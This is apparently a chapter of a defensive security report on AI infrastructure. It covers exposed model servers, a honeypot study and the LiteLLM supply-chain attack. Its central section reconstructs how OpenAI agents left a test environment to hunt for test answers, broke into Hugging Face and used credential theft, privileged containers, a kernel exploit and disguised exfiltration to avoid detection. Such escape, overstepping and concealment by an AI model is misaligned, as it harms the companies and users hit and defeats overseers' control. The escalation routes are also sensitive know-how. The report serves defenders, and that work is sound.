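| Gradio | Demonstrating models | 9,729 | 370 | 16% |
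| vLLM | Running models | 6,077 | 362 | 2.8% |

Applying each program's rate to its total gives about 133,000 services that answered requests from strangers, and about 94% of them ran Ollama. The contrast with Open WebUI, which people often install alongside Ollama, suggests that exposure depends more on a program's design than on its users' carelessness. But a low rate can also mean that only the web page was reachable and the functions behind it were elsewhere.

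The open Ollama servers also varied in what they let a stranger do. About three quarters of the sample listed their models, and 57% responded to requests for text. The address for deleting a model responded on 28%. Hou and colleagues say they sent only harmless, read-only requests, so a response from that address suggests that a stranger might have been able to delete a model but doesn't prove it.

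Honeypots, which are fake systems that security researchers set up to watch attackers, may have inflated the figures. One that imitates Ollama will usually answer without a login. In *Ollama Drama*, the internet-scanning company Censys reported that more than 70% of apparent Ollama hosts on an Amazon network ran 49 or more services at once, while no host at the German company Hetzner ran more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots. When it excluded every host with more than 45 services, about 10,600 Ollama services remained. Amazon was also the largest host in the data of Hou and colleagues, with 88,257 services of all kinds. They also found 6,206 entries that shared one domain name and two network addresses, which they attributed to automated hosting.

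The length of a search also affects the count. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* describes a search by the security companies Censys and SentinelOne that found 175,000 Ollama hosts over 293 days, but about 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. Many of the rest may have been online only briefly. Tens of thousands of real Ollama servers probably stay open for long, though the security company Cyera estimated in May 2026 that about 300,000 were exposed. Few of these servers are likely to belong to leading AI developers. The counts include hobbyists, universities and small companies, and are weak evidence about the clusters on which the largest models are trained.

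An open model server can expose more than the model, so it is a risk even when the model is free to download. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that SentinelOne and Censys found that 48% of the exposed Ollama hosts offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other services. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) explains a flaw that let a stranger copy parts of a server's memory with three requests, and so obtain API keys or other users' conversations. Ollama released a corrected version ten weeks before Cyera published the flaw, but servers that had not been updated and had no firewall or login in front of them were still exposed.

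### What strangers send to an open server

Scans can count exposed services, but a honeypot can record who tries to access them. Hammouchi and Lenzini built InferD, a honeypot that imitates 14 AI services, including Ollama, vLLM, Jupyter and the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. It contains no model, replies only with prepared answers, and never runs anything a visitor submits. They ran one copy on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026 without advertising it.

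The first requests arrived within hours. By the end, InferD had recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries, or about 430 a day. Most were not attacks. About 71% of the addresses sent only one request, and a substantial share belonged to known scanning services. Nearly two thirds of all requests were for the front page or the list of models. Such requests can be the first step in building a list of targets, but researchers also send them to measure exposure.

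Three addresses behaved differently, sending 601 requests between them to InferD's imitation of LiteLLM, a program that forwards prompts to many model services and therefore holds keys for them. LiteLLM's feature for testing a connection to an outside tool can start a program named in the request. The attackers used it to submit a program that would search the machine for about 80 kinds of named credential, read LiteLLM's settings, obtain the server's own cloud identity and use that identity to open the company's secrets managers. Someone was evidently still developing the program, because another version arrived three days after the first with added code for Azure and for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers.

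The program would have returned the stolen keys inside the server's normal reply. A defender who watched only for unfamiliar outgoing connections would have missed the theft, so it is safer to require a login that blocks the first request.

These results come from one server over a short period, and Hammouchi and Lenzini present them as a test of their tool, not as a measurement of attacks in general. Visitors stole nothing from InferD, so it recorded attempts but no harm. Nobody used its decoy keys, and no AI agent carried out a long series of actions on it. Skilled attackers may have recognised it as a fake, since it cannot solve a simple problem and replies faster than a real model could. It did not imitate Ray, so it adds no evidence about the Ray campaign.

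### Finding what is open and closing it

The first step is to list every system that can be reached from the internet. A security team can collect the company's domain names and the network addresses in its cloud accounts, then scan every port on all of them from a computer with no special access. The addresses matter because more than 210,000 of the services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name, so a search by name would have missed them. A scan of the company's own addresses won't reveal a CMS or an app database that another firm runs, so the team has to find those through invoices, login records and conversations with staff. Each system on the list needs an owner who can explain why it is public, and the team should close any that nobody can explain.

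The next step is to deny access by default, so that a service stays closed until someone deliberately opens it. Administrators can block all incoming traffic except to named services, forbid public buckets across a whole cloud account, and keep uploads private until someone publishes them. People will still forget settings, but the mistake will then block legitimate users, who will report it, rather than expose a service without anyone complaining. Denying access by default also delays researchers who have a good reason to open something, and some will find a way around the restrictions if approval takes a week.

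Notebooks, Ollama servers and Ray dashboards rarely need to face the internet, because staff can reach them through the company's private network. FastNetMon recommends restricting Ray's dashboard with firewall rules and a login, and notes that Anyscale, which originally developed Ray, offers a tool for checking whether a cluster's ports are open. Such a test is better evidence that the ports are closed than the firewall's list of rules. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that container software edits its host's firewall directly, and that rules set at a higher level do not stop traffic the container software has already allowed.

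Services that outsiders must reach need authentication, and the team should check that it keeps strangers out. The app Chat & Ask AI stored its users' conversations in Firebase, a Google service for building apps. According to 404 Media, Firebase's default settings made it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user with access to the stored data. A researcher who goes by Harry reached 300 million messages from more than 25 million people and copied a sample of about a million. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that he then found the same weakness in 103 of 200 iPhone apps he tested. The app's maker fixed the problem within hours of his message in January 2026, but it is hard to know who had copied the data before then. A team can test for this weakness by creating a new account and trying to read another user's conversations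 with it. If a program has no login, as with Ollama, engineers can put it behind a proxy that checks each visitor's identity before passing the request on.

A shared link gives access to anyone who has it, so it should expire on a set date, open only the folder the recipient needs, and allow reading but not writing. Microsoft's researchers could also have put the public training material in its own storage account, so that even an overly broad link would have exposed nothing private. An expiry date does not help if a search engine copies the page first. In July 2026, at least 200 conversations that Claude users had shared by link appeared in Google's results, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*.

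Engineers can catch many of these errors before a system goes live. They often write cloud settings in files, so the build pipeline can check them like any other code and reject a change that makes a bucket public or opens a database port to every address. After that, a computer outside the company should try to list the contents of the new system, read a file and write a harmless one. The write test matters most for training data, because a stranger with write access could add poisoned examples. Test environments that should have no internet connection also need a check from the inside, to confirm that they can't reach the internet.

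Packages need their own inspection because a developer can withdraw a published release but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. The pipeline should build the package exactly as it will ship, unpack it and compare the contents with a list of approved files. It should also stop if the package is unexpectedly larger than the previous release. File names are not always enough to go on, since a single debugging file can contain a program's entire original source. A person can then review anything unexpected before release.

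These checks lose value as settings change, so the team has to repeat them. If a company scans every 30 days and servers become exposed at random times, an open server will go unnoticed for 15 days on average. A daily scan reduces that to 12 hours, which is still longer than some strangers will need, given how soon they found InferD. Scanning whenever someone changes a firewall rule or adds an address shortens the delay further. When a scan finds an open system, the team should close it at once, keep the access logs and a copy of the old settings, and revoke any secrets the system held.

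## Limiting and detecting an intruder's movement in cloud accounts and clusters

Some systems have to accept files from strangers, and closing ports does not protect them from a dangerous file. Once an intruder controls one program, the damage depends on the permissions of that program and its machine, and on how soon someone responds.

### How cloud permissions work

A cloud account keeps a list of identities and, for each one, a policy that sets out what it may do. Some identities belong to people, and others, called service accounts, belong to programs. An engineer signs in with a password and a second factor, then takes on a role, such as "read training logs", for a few hours. The platform gives each program a token for its service account, usually as a file inside the program's container.

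Machines need identities too, because a rented machine must join its cluster and attach its disks before anyone logs in. Software on the machine gets temporary credentials for this by sending a request to the metadata service at a local address. Unless an administrator blocks access to the service, any container on the machine can send the same request and receive the same credentials.

Kubernetes, the container management system, has a second set of permissions inside the cluster. Programs and people send requests to a central program, the API server, which checks whether the requester's role allows them to start a container, read a stored secret or obtain a token. The API server can also accept a machine's cloud credentials, so anyone who has them can make requests as that machine.

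Suppose a worker, a program that takes jobs from a queue, has to display the first rows of an uploaded dataset. It needs only to read one file and write one result. But its settings also contain a database password, and it can get its machine's credentials from the metadata service. The machine can request tokens for other programs, including a storage driver with broad rights that attaches disks throughout the cluster. An engineer had a reason for granting each permission, but perhaps nobody considered them together. cloudmagazin (2026), an online magazine about cloud computing, points out that one set of credentials with many rights is easier to manage than four separate sets. An intruder who takes over such a worker may not need a second software flaw to reach the rest of the cluster.

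### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, suffered an intrusion of this kind in July 2026. The attackers were AI agents run by OpenAI that had left a test environment and were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its own technical report in August.

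Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company later corrected its wording on the duration. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 4,914 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got in. The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions that investigators could recover.

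The agents entered through the workers that process uploaded datasets. The security company Rapid7 notes that datasets and the scripts that load them often behave like executable code, even though they look like research material. One weakness involved HDF5, a format for large tables of numbers that lets a file keep its data in a second file. The agents uploaded an HDF5 file that gave a location on the worker itself as the source of its data. When the worker prepared the dataset's first rows, it returned its own settings, including passwords and tokens. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that Hugging Face had restricted the web addresses from which workers could fetch data, but not their access to local files.

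According to OpenAI, a worker's settings first leaked at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. At 16:07 the agents ran their first command on a worker. They had found a setting that was meant to hold a number but that the worker processed as a template (text with blanks for a program to fill in). The template language could run Python code. By OpenAI's count, the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

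From then on, the agents mostly used permissions that already existed. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a security blogger's analysis drafted with AI tools, describes each step. The agents took a machine's credentials from the metadata service and used them to request tokens for the storage driver, which the API server issued with a 24-hour lifetime. The storage driver's role could create containers anywhere in the cluster. The agents used it to start a privileged container with the machine's whole file system attached, which gave them root on the machine. They then spread to eleven machines, using containers that replaced themselves if deleted.

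The machine's own role was fairly narrow. OpenAI reports that another agent obtained the same kind of machine credentials and tried to use them to read the cluster's secrets directly, but the API server rejected the request. The agents got much further by using the machine's ability to obtain tokens for more powerful programs. A review that listed only the machine's direct permissions would have missed this route.

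One stored object in the cluster held 136 keys. According to the security company SecureLayer7, they included a key to Hugging Face's private network and a credential for an internal tool that manages access to clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly given the tool one credential for several clusters and placed it in Kubernetes' group of unrestricted administrators. At 22:43 on Saturday, less than seven hours after their first command, the agents used the credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to only one cluster and a privileged container in another. Either way, the shared credential mattered more than the agents' speed, since a person who had stolen it would have gained the same access within hours, according to trackr.live.

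The private-network key let the agents enrol an outside machine in Hugging Face's internal network. Some of the protection around the company's source code relied on requests coming from inside that network, so the agents got past it and downloaded four private repositories. They also stole the private key Hugging Face uses to sign identity tokens. A stolen token expires, but anyone with the signing key can keep making new ones. The agents used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

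### What the agents read and changed

Hugging Face and OpenAI have both described the extent of the access.

| System | What the agents read | What investigators found changed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' datasets | Five, apparently connected with the test | No tampering |
| Database behind the dataset service | Internal records, including search queries | No writes from the machines examined |
| Source code | Four private repositories | One repository modified, but the change never merged |
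| Public models and hosted apps | Anyone can read these | No tampering |
| Published packages and container images | Anyone can read these | Copies matched their expected fingerprints |
| Clusters | Stored secrets, including the object with 136 keys | New containers, some with full control of their machines |

OpenAI says that its agents modified a private repository, proposed the change for merging and triggered an automatic test that sent a signal over the network. Someone then closed the proposal and deleted the branch. noze's summary of the timeline says that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports a narrower finding, that no unauthorised change shipped to users, which is compatible with OpenAI's account.

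Hugging Face's other findings are also limited. It saw no sign of bulk copying from the database, but the agents copied source code and large files from elsewhere. It found no tampering with public datasets, but the agents wrote to datasets on its site. They used one to pass commands to the captured workers and others to store encrypted copies of private data.

Some of Hugging Face's defences worked. Its controls blocked 84 attempts to use stores of credentials and cluster keys, and a rule about what the build pipeline may run prevented malicious changes to build scripts. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira as saying that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder who wanted to do damage might have used the same permissions to delete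 a great deal.

### Why the alerts did not bring a fast response

The agents did 44% of their recorded work on Saturday, 11 July, and Hugging Face's monitoring detected it. Several tools produced warnings, which a triage system based on a language model linked into signs of an attack. But according to ZenML, the system did not rate the attack as serious enough to call the engineer on duty. noze says the missing step was linking the warnings, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits that step with revealing the intrusion.

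Detection was difficult for other reasons as well. The agents' few successful actions were hidden among thousands that led nowhere, according to passages in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents also sent commands and stolen data through public websites and Hugging Face's own datasets. A filter that looks for connections to known criminal addresses would probably have missed this traffic because the sites had good reputations.

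Many of the requests were normal for a cluster. Machines constantly obtain tokens for the programs they run, so an alert for every request would produce so many false alarms that staff would soon switch it off. trackr.live suggests alerting when a machine requests a token for a program that isn't running on it. A program that lists its permissions and then requests new tokens or starts a privileged container is also suspicious, though management tools sometimes list permissions for legitimate reasons. A team therefore needs to observe its cluster for a couple of weeks before setting the alert threshold.

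These checks need records that a company may not have. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, the log of requests to the API server is off by default, and the customer pays to collect and store it. Amazon's separate service for detecting stolen machine credentials may come to treat the activity as normal if it continues, and stop reporting it. A company should therefore investigate the first warning, and should not assume the intruder has left if the warnings stop.

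Refused requests can be useful warnings. A worker that displays datasets doesn't need cluster keys, so even one refused request for them deserves attention. A security team can also plant a decoy key that no program uses and treat any attempted use as an emergency. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The responder also needs the authority to stop suspicious activity. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the scan to agents in a security test but let the test continue. Eight days later they discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts about its models, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the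 alert is false. Such a rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it gives a tired engineer a clear default.

### Closing the routes between systems

The agents would have needed a different plan if Hugging Face's workers had held fewer secrets. A company can process each untrusted file in a virtual machine with its own operating system, then delete the machine after the job. That machine should receive only the file it needs, with no passwords and no connection to internal systems. Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses in its dataset processing, but the next flaw may be in another file format, and an isolated worker would limit the damage from that one too. Isolation slows processing somewhat, uses some extra memory, and can break loading scripts that fetch data from elsewhere.

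The database shows why it is dangerous to leave passwords in a worker's settings. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that the agents used a password that never expired to log in to it six minutes after gaining root on a machine. Delinea sells access-control software, but the example doesn't depend on its product. A short-lived credential for one dataset would have been much less useful to the agents.

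Hugging Face has also blocked its workers' access to the metadata service. Administrators need to test such a block carefully, because a common setting, which limits how far the service's replies can travel, stops ordinary containers from using the service but not those that share the machine's network connection. Some system programs need the service, so administrators have to find them and make exceptions before blocking everything else.

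Even when a role allows someone to create containers, an admission rule can reject a container that asks for the machine's whole file system. SecureLayer7 argues that such a rule would have stopped the agents' privileged container and forced them to continue with fewer rights. Hugging Face has tightened its admission rules. The storage driver's role was also too broad, because a program that attaches disks should not have been able to start containers throughout the cluster. Admission rules are weaker against someone with full administrator rights, who may be able to change them.

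If each cluster had had its own credential, one stolen key would have given access to only one cluster. Hugging Face has now given each cluster its own credential and corrected the tool that had shown a single client the full list of clusters. Separating credentials this way is segmentation, the division of a network or set of systems so that access to one part does not give access to the others. It fails if an administrator puts all the new keys in one store that a worker can read. The private network needs segmentation too. A machine that joins it should be able to reach only the services it needs, and source code should require its own login even for requests from inside the network.

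The signing key is harder to protect. Kubernetes can encrypt its stored secrets, but the API server decrypts them for anyone with permission to read them, and the agents had that permission. A company can instead keep the key in a service that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who controls a program allowed to request signatures could still ask for false tokens, so trackr.live recommends placing a small program in front of the service to reject tokens that are for the wrong user or last too long. The drawback is that no program can get a new token while the signing service is down.

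### Responding to an intrusion

Responders should first contain the intruder. At Hugging Face, responders identified the program that read dataset configurations, shut it down and cut its access to the internal network. They also arranged for the outside machine that the agents were working from to be shut down. Deleting the agents' containers would not have been enough, because the containers replaced themselves. Before deleting anything, responders should copy logs and disks, since these may hold the only record of the intrusion.

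Responders rotate credentials after cutting off the intruder's access to the cluster's secrets, because an intruder who can still read them may collect the new keys too. Hugging Face replaced keys for its private network, databases, cloud accounts and token signing, even in clusters that the agents had not directly entered. An old signing key can still work for a while after it is replaced, because services that check tokens often keep a copy of its public half. Each service will accept tokens forged with the old key until it drops that copy or the tokens expire.

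After an intrusion, responders have to replace keys and also clear out places where the intruder could have left copies, because a leftover copy can undo the response. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model on OpenAI's own systems found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of a storage server. They used it to make a new administrator token, which the server accepted.

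Next, the team rebuilds affected machines from trusted copies, because a cleaned machine may still contain a hidden program or an extra account, especially if the intruder had root access. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised core clusters from scratch. Rebuilding an AI cluster can interrupt long training jobs, so a company should know in advance which checkpoints and settings it would use to restart them.

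The team can begin reconstructing the intrusion while this work continues. It needs to find out which identities the intruder used, what each one could reach and which records are missing. Responders often have to return to earlier steps, because they must replace every newly discovered key.

A company should disclose an intrusion without waiting to finish reconstructing it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days after the agents' last recorded action, before it knew who was responsible or whether customers' data was affected. It advised users to replace their access tokens and informed the police. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. The match helped both companies realise that they were investigating the same incident.

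Hugging Face corrected its account as it learned more. On 30 July it clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI based its test on, played no part in OpenAI's run, and that an unknown third party set up the service on the outside machine. It also softened its description of the five customer datasets, saying that their names and files suggested a connection with the test. Dated corrections like these show customers which earlier statements they should no longer rely on.

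### Using AI to read the logs

Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the timeline, match actions to stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. SANS, a security training organisation, gives a smaller saving, from three or four days to about one. No one has published a controlled comparison, but both figures suggest that the models saved a lot of time.

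Investigators first tried models hosted by other companies. They had to submit the agents' real commands and attack code, and the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It ran a compressed version on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

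Investigators used GLM-5.2 to help work out that the agents had disguised their data by splitting it into pieces, compressing it and scrambling it with a key. An ordinary search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and decoding the data revealed the rest. Without decoding it, Hugging Face might have left many stolen keys in use.

Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident. It hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the forensics specialist Rob T. Lee met similar refusals in his own tests, according to SANS. Defenders should test the model on old logs beforehand, and people should check its conclusions against the original records. Hugging Face does not argue for removing hosted models' safeguards, which also make those models less useful to attackers.

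### What customers of shared GPU hosts must leave to the provider

A company that rents GPUs may share a physical machine with other customers. It controls its own programs, logins and network rules, but the provider controls the machine. If the provider separates customers with containers, they share a kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel may then let one customer escape a container and reach the others' data. Virtual machines usually provide stronger separation because each has its own kernel, though the software that separates them can also have flaws.

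On 19 July 2026, agents inside a container at OpenAI saw that the machine's version of Linux had a publicly known kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded exploit code, adapted it to the machine, gained root outside the container and moved to connected systems. The cluster was OpenAI's own, but on a GPU host shared with other companies, a flaw like this could expose other customers' prompts, keys and weights, however carefully those customers had configured their own containers.

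A customer of a shared host usually cannot patch the host or read its logs to see whether another customer's workload has escaped its isolation. Before signing, the customer can ask whether the provider uses containers or virtual machines, how quickly it patches kernel and GPU driver flaws, and whether it will tell customers about an escape. For its most sensitive work, the customer can rent a whole machine, which avoids sharing with other customers but still leaves it dependent on the provider's staff and management systems. OpenAI has since required virtual machines for the research environment involved in its incident.

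The agents attacked Hugging Face from a container that a customer was running at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The customer had left a service open without a login, and the agents used it to gain root inside the container. Modal says that its platform and its isolation between customers held. Such isolation can keep an intruder from reaching other customers, but it does not secure a service that a customer leaves open.

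## Checking the software, model files and data that enter training

Even on a network with no open ports or leaked keys, AI developers install other people's software, download their models and train on text from websites and vendors. The code hidden in a dataset at Hugging Face shows how such material can carry an attack. Criminals have used software packages to break into real AI companies. People have also uploaded malicious model files to public sites, but it is much harder to find a developer who has confirmed a loss from one. The evidence that an outsider could plant a hidden behaviour in a large language model through its training data comes from experiments.

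### From a security scanner to a data vendor

Trivy is a free program that searches software for known flaws. Many companies run it in their build pipelines, where it may be able to read the pipeline's secrets. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used Trivy to reach LiteLLM, a program that forwards prompts to different model services. Intruders then used LiteLLM to reach Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI developers.

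The first stolen credential belonged to Trivy's own developers. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, says attackers exploited a misconfiguration in its GitHub automation in late February and stole a token with broad rights. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some that still worked. On 19 March the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build pipelines. A tag is a label that points to one saved state of the code, and anyone with enough rights can move it. A pipeline set to use a version that had previously been safe could therefore receive malicious code.

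The next credential belonged to LiteLLM, whose pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), the malicious code copied the token LiteLLM used to publish releases on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload their own version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. They didn't have to change LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub.

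Both versions contained a program that searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys, Kubernetes tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. In 1.82.7 the program ran when someone loaded LiteLLM's prompt-forwarding server. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The program also installed a backdoor that checked for new instructions every five minutes. On a Kubernetes cluster it tried to read all the stored secrets and start a privileged container on every machine, the same step that later gave the agents root at Hugging Face.

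A mistake in the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 led to its discovery. Callum McMahon, who works at FutureSearch, was testing a plugin for a coding tool, and the plugin had installed this version without his choosing it. The malware started a second copy of Python, which ran the malware again, and so on until his computer ran out of memory and froze. FutureSearch soon warned other users in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). When users began discussing the problem on GitHub, the attackers posted 88 comments in 102 seconds from hijacked accounts, then closed the discussion using the account of LiteLLM's chief executive.

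Mercor, which recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data, was one of the companies that installed a malicious version. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. PyPI removed the packages on 24 March, but this could not shut out an intruder who already had access. Mercor's public statements do not identify the credentials the intruder used.

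### How long the packages were available and whom they reached

Accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*, while Snyk estimates about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads, at 2 hours 32 minutes.

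PyPI's figure is the best of these because its staff imposed the quarantine and can see when they did. The 40-minute figure also conflicts with other evidence. McMahon opened his public warning 69 minutes after the first upload, and PyPI received its first report after 79 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, while LiteLLM's usual rate for all its versions is about 1,700. The programmer Simon Willison relayed a lower count of 46,996 downloads on his blog (Willison (2026)), but it is based on the assumption that the versions were available for 46 minutes, so it probably covers only part of the exposure.

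The number of downloads is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one company's build pipeline may install the same package many times a day. Two security companies gave a better indication in August, after examining files that the attackers had collected. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that one of them, Hudson Rock, found 433,909 files, including 118,829 copies of data from build machines, which it linked to 2,488 business domains. The other, CloudSEK, counted more than 2,500 organisations.

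The Hacker News (2026) cautions that CloudSEK's total is not a count of victims. CloudSEK got the files from confidential sources and attributed them to this campaign on its own judgement. Some may have come through Trivy rather than LiteLLM, and a company's name can appear in a stolen file because a supplier held one of its passwords. Some reports also say that the attackers compromised 434,000 build pipelines, but that number matches the count of files, so it is probably a mix-up. The campaign appears to have exposed material connected with roughly 2,500 organisations, an unknown share of which suffered a break-in.

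Some victims were still exposed in August. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) had warned companies about the group in July. According to HSToday's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks Impacting Widely Used Software Tools*, the FBI advised them to treat stolen data and credentials as a lasting risk because the group publishes victims' names and threatens to release their data.

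Mercor has confirmed smaller losses than the thieves claimed. It has confirmed that the intruder downloaded data from its systems, including personal information about some of its specialists. In June, Mercor (2026) said that this affected "only a very limited subset" of nearly five million people. It did not give a number, and even 1% would be nearly 50,000 people. The company found that no employee data was involved and saw no evidence of fraud. It described the effect on customers' information as very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

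The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Mercor has not confirmed either claim, but its wording does not rule out the loss of some customer data.

Meta has stopped working with Mercor, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor says that "all frontier labs" have increased their work with it since the breach. Both statements can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. Meta's decision is not evidence that the thieves obtained its training data.

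### Fixed versions, delayed upgrades and separate credentials

Pinning a package, which means naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest one, would have protected most of the companies that installed the malicious LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that customers who used its official container image were safe because the image pinned its packages. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. According to the analysis that Willison cites, 88% of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had version requirements loose enough to allow the malicious versions, or none at all.

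A version number alone is a weak pin. The attackers moved Trivy's tags, so a pipeline that named a version by its tag could still receive their code. Naming a file's fingerprint, or hash, a short string computed from its contents, is safer. If the file changes, so does its fingerprint, and the installer rejects it. A lock file records the fingerprints of all the packages a program needs, including those that other packages bring in, as McMahon's plugin brought in LiteLLM. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" does not make a lock file, because it records only names and version numbers.

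Fingerprints also protect against an attacker who adds a malicious file to an old release. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could have done this on PyPI. The site now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Seth Larson, PyPI's security developer, whom Willison quotes, knew of no case in which an attacker had added files to old releases this way.

Fingerprints would not have protected an engineer who updated the lock file during those two and a half hours. The update would have recorded the malicious package's fingerprint, so the package would have passed every later check. Snyk notes that the packages passed all the standard integrity checks because the attackers had published them with genuine credentials.

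Delaying upgrades deals with this problem. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore releases published in the last three days, so that researchers have time to find malware first. The same campaign put malicious versions of the Telnyx package on PyPI, where they stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes. Even a one-day delay would have blocked the malicious versions of both packages.

However, an engineer who waits three days for every upgrade also waits three days for security fixes. Two popular upgrade tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore exempt security updates from the delay by default. A delay also helps only if somebody else finds the malware in time. McMahon noticed it because it crashed his computer, and a better-written version might have gone unnoticed for more than three days. A rule based on a version's age also would not have protected a pipeline that fetched Trivy by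 an old tag, because the version would have looked old.

Keeping publishing credentials separate could have stopped the attack earlier, before the attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff explain that every step of LiteLLM's pipeline shared one environment, which contained permanent publishing credentials. The security scanner, Trivy, needed to read the code but not to publish releases. If it had run without access to the PyPI token, its malicious version could still have copied the source code, which was already public, but not the token that let the attackers replace LiteLLM's releases. LiteLLM has since separated its tests, security scans and publishing.

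It has also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces the permanent token with a short-lived credential for each release. Malicious code inside the publishing job could still request a credential. PyPI also recommends that a person approve each release. In this case the attackers also controlled the chief executive's GitHub account, so someone else would have needed to give the approval.

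A company in Mercor's position could not fix LiteLLM's pipeline, but besides pinning package versions and delaying updates, it could have given the machines that install packages only the permissions they needed and let them connect only to approved addresses. The attackers registered the address that received the stolen data one day before the attack, so no sensible list would have included it.

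Comparing the packages with their public source code would have exposed both malicious LiteLLM versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, because the malicious code was not in the repository. After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the matching code on GitHub and found no differences. This check is easy for packages written in plain Python but harder for those that a build tool has translated into machine code, because the finished file looks nothing like its source.

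Snyk advises anyone who installed one of the malicious versions to replace every credential on the machine and start again in a fresh environment. Upgrading to a clean version would leave the backdoor in place.

### Model files that run code

A Pickle file can run code as it loads because it is a list of steps for rebuilding a Python object. Some objects can only be rebuilt by running code, so a step can make Python call a function with given inputs. An attacker can write a step that calls a function for running system commands and passes it a command that downloads malware.

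People have put such files on public sites. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, a site that developers use every day. One opened a connection that let someone else control the computer that loaded it. The connection led to an address on a South Korean research network, and JFrog thought that researchers might have uploaded the file as a test. JFrog did not identify any company that had lost anything to these files.

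Scanners look through a file's steps for dangerous functions without running them. Hugging Face scans uploads this way, and the method catches simple attacks. A scanner that relies on a list of forbidden functions will miss any dangerous function not on the list. A scanner can also fail to read a file that Python will partly run. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose Pickle data broke off with an error just after the malicious step. The scanner reported the error but did not flag the files as dangerous. Python runs the steps in order, so it would have run the malicious one before reaching the error.

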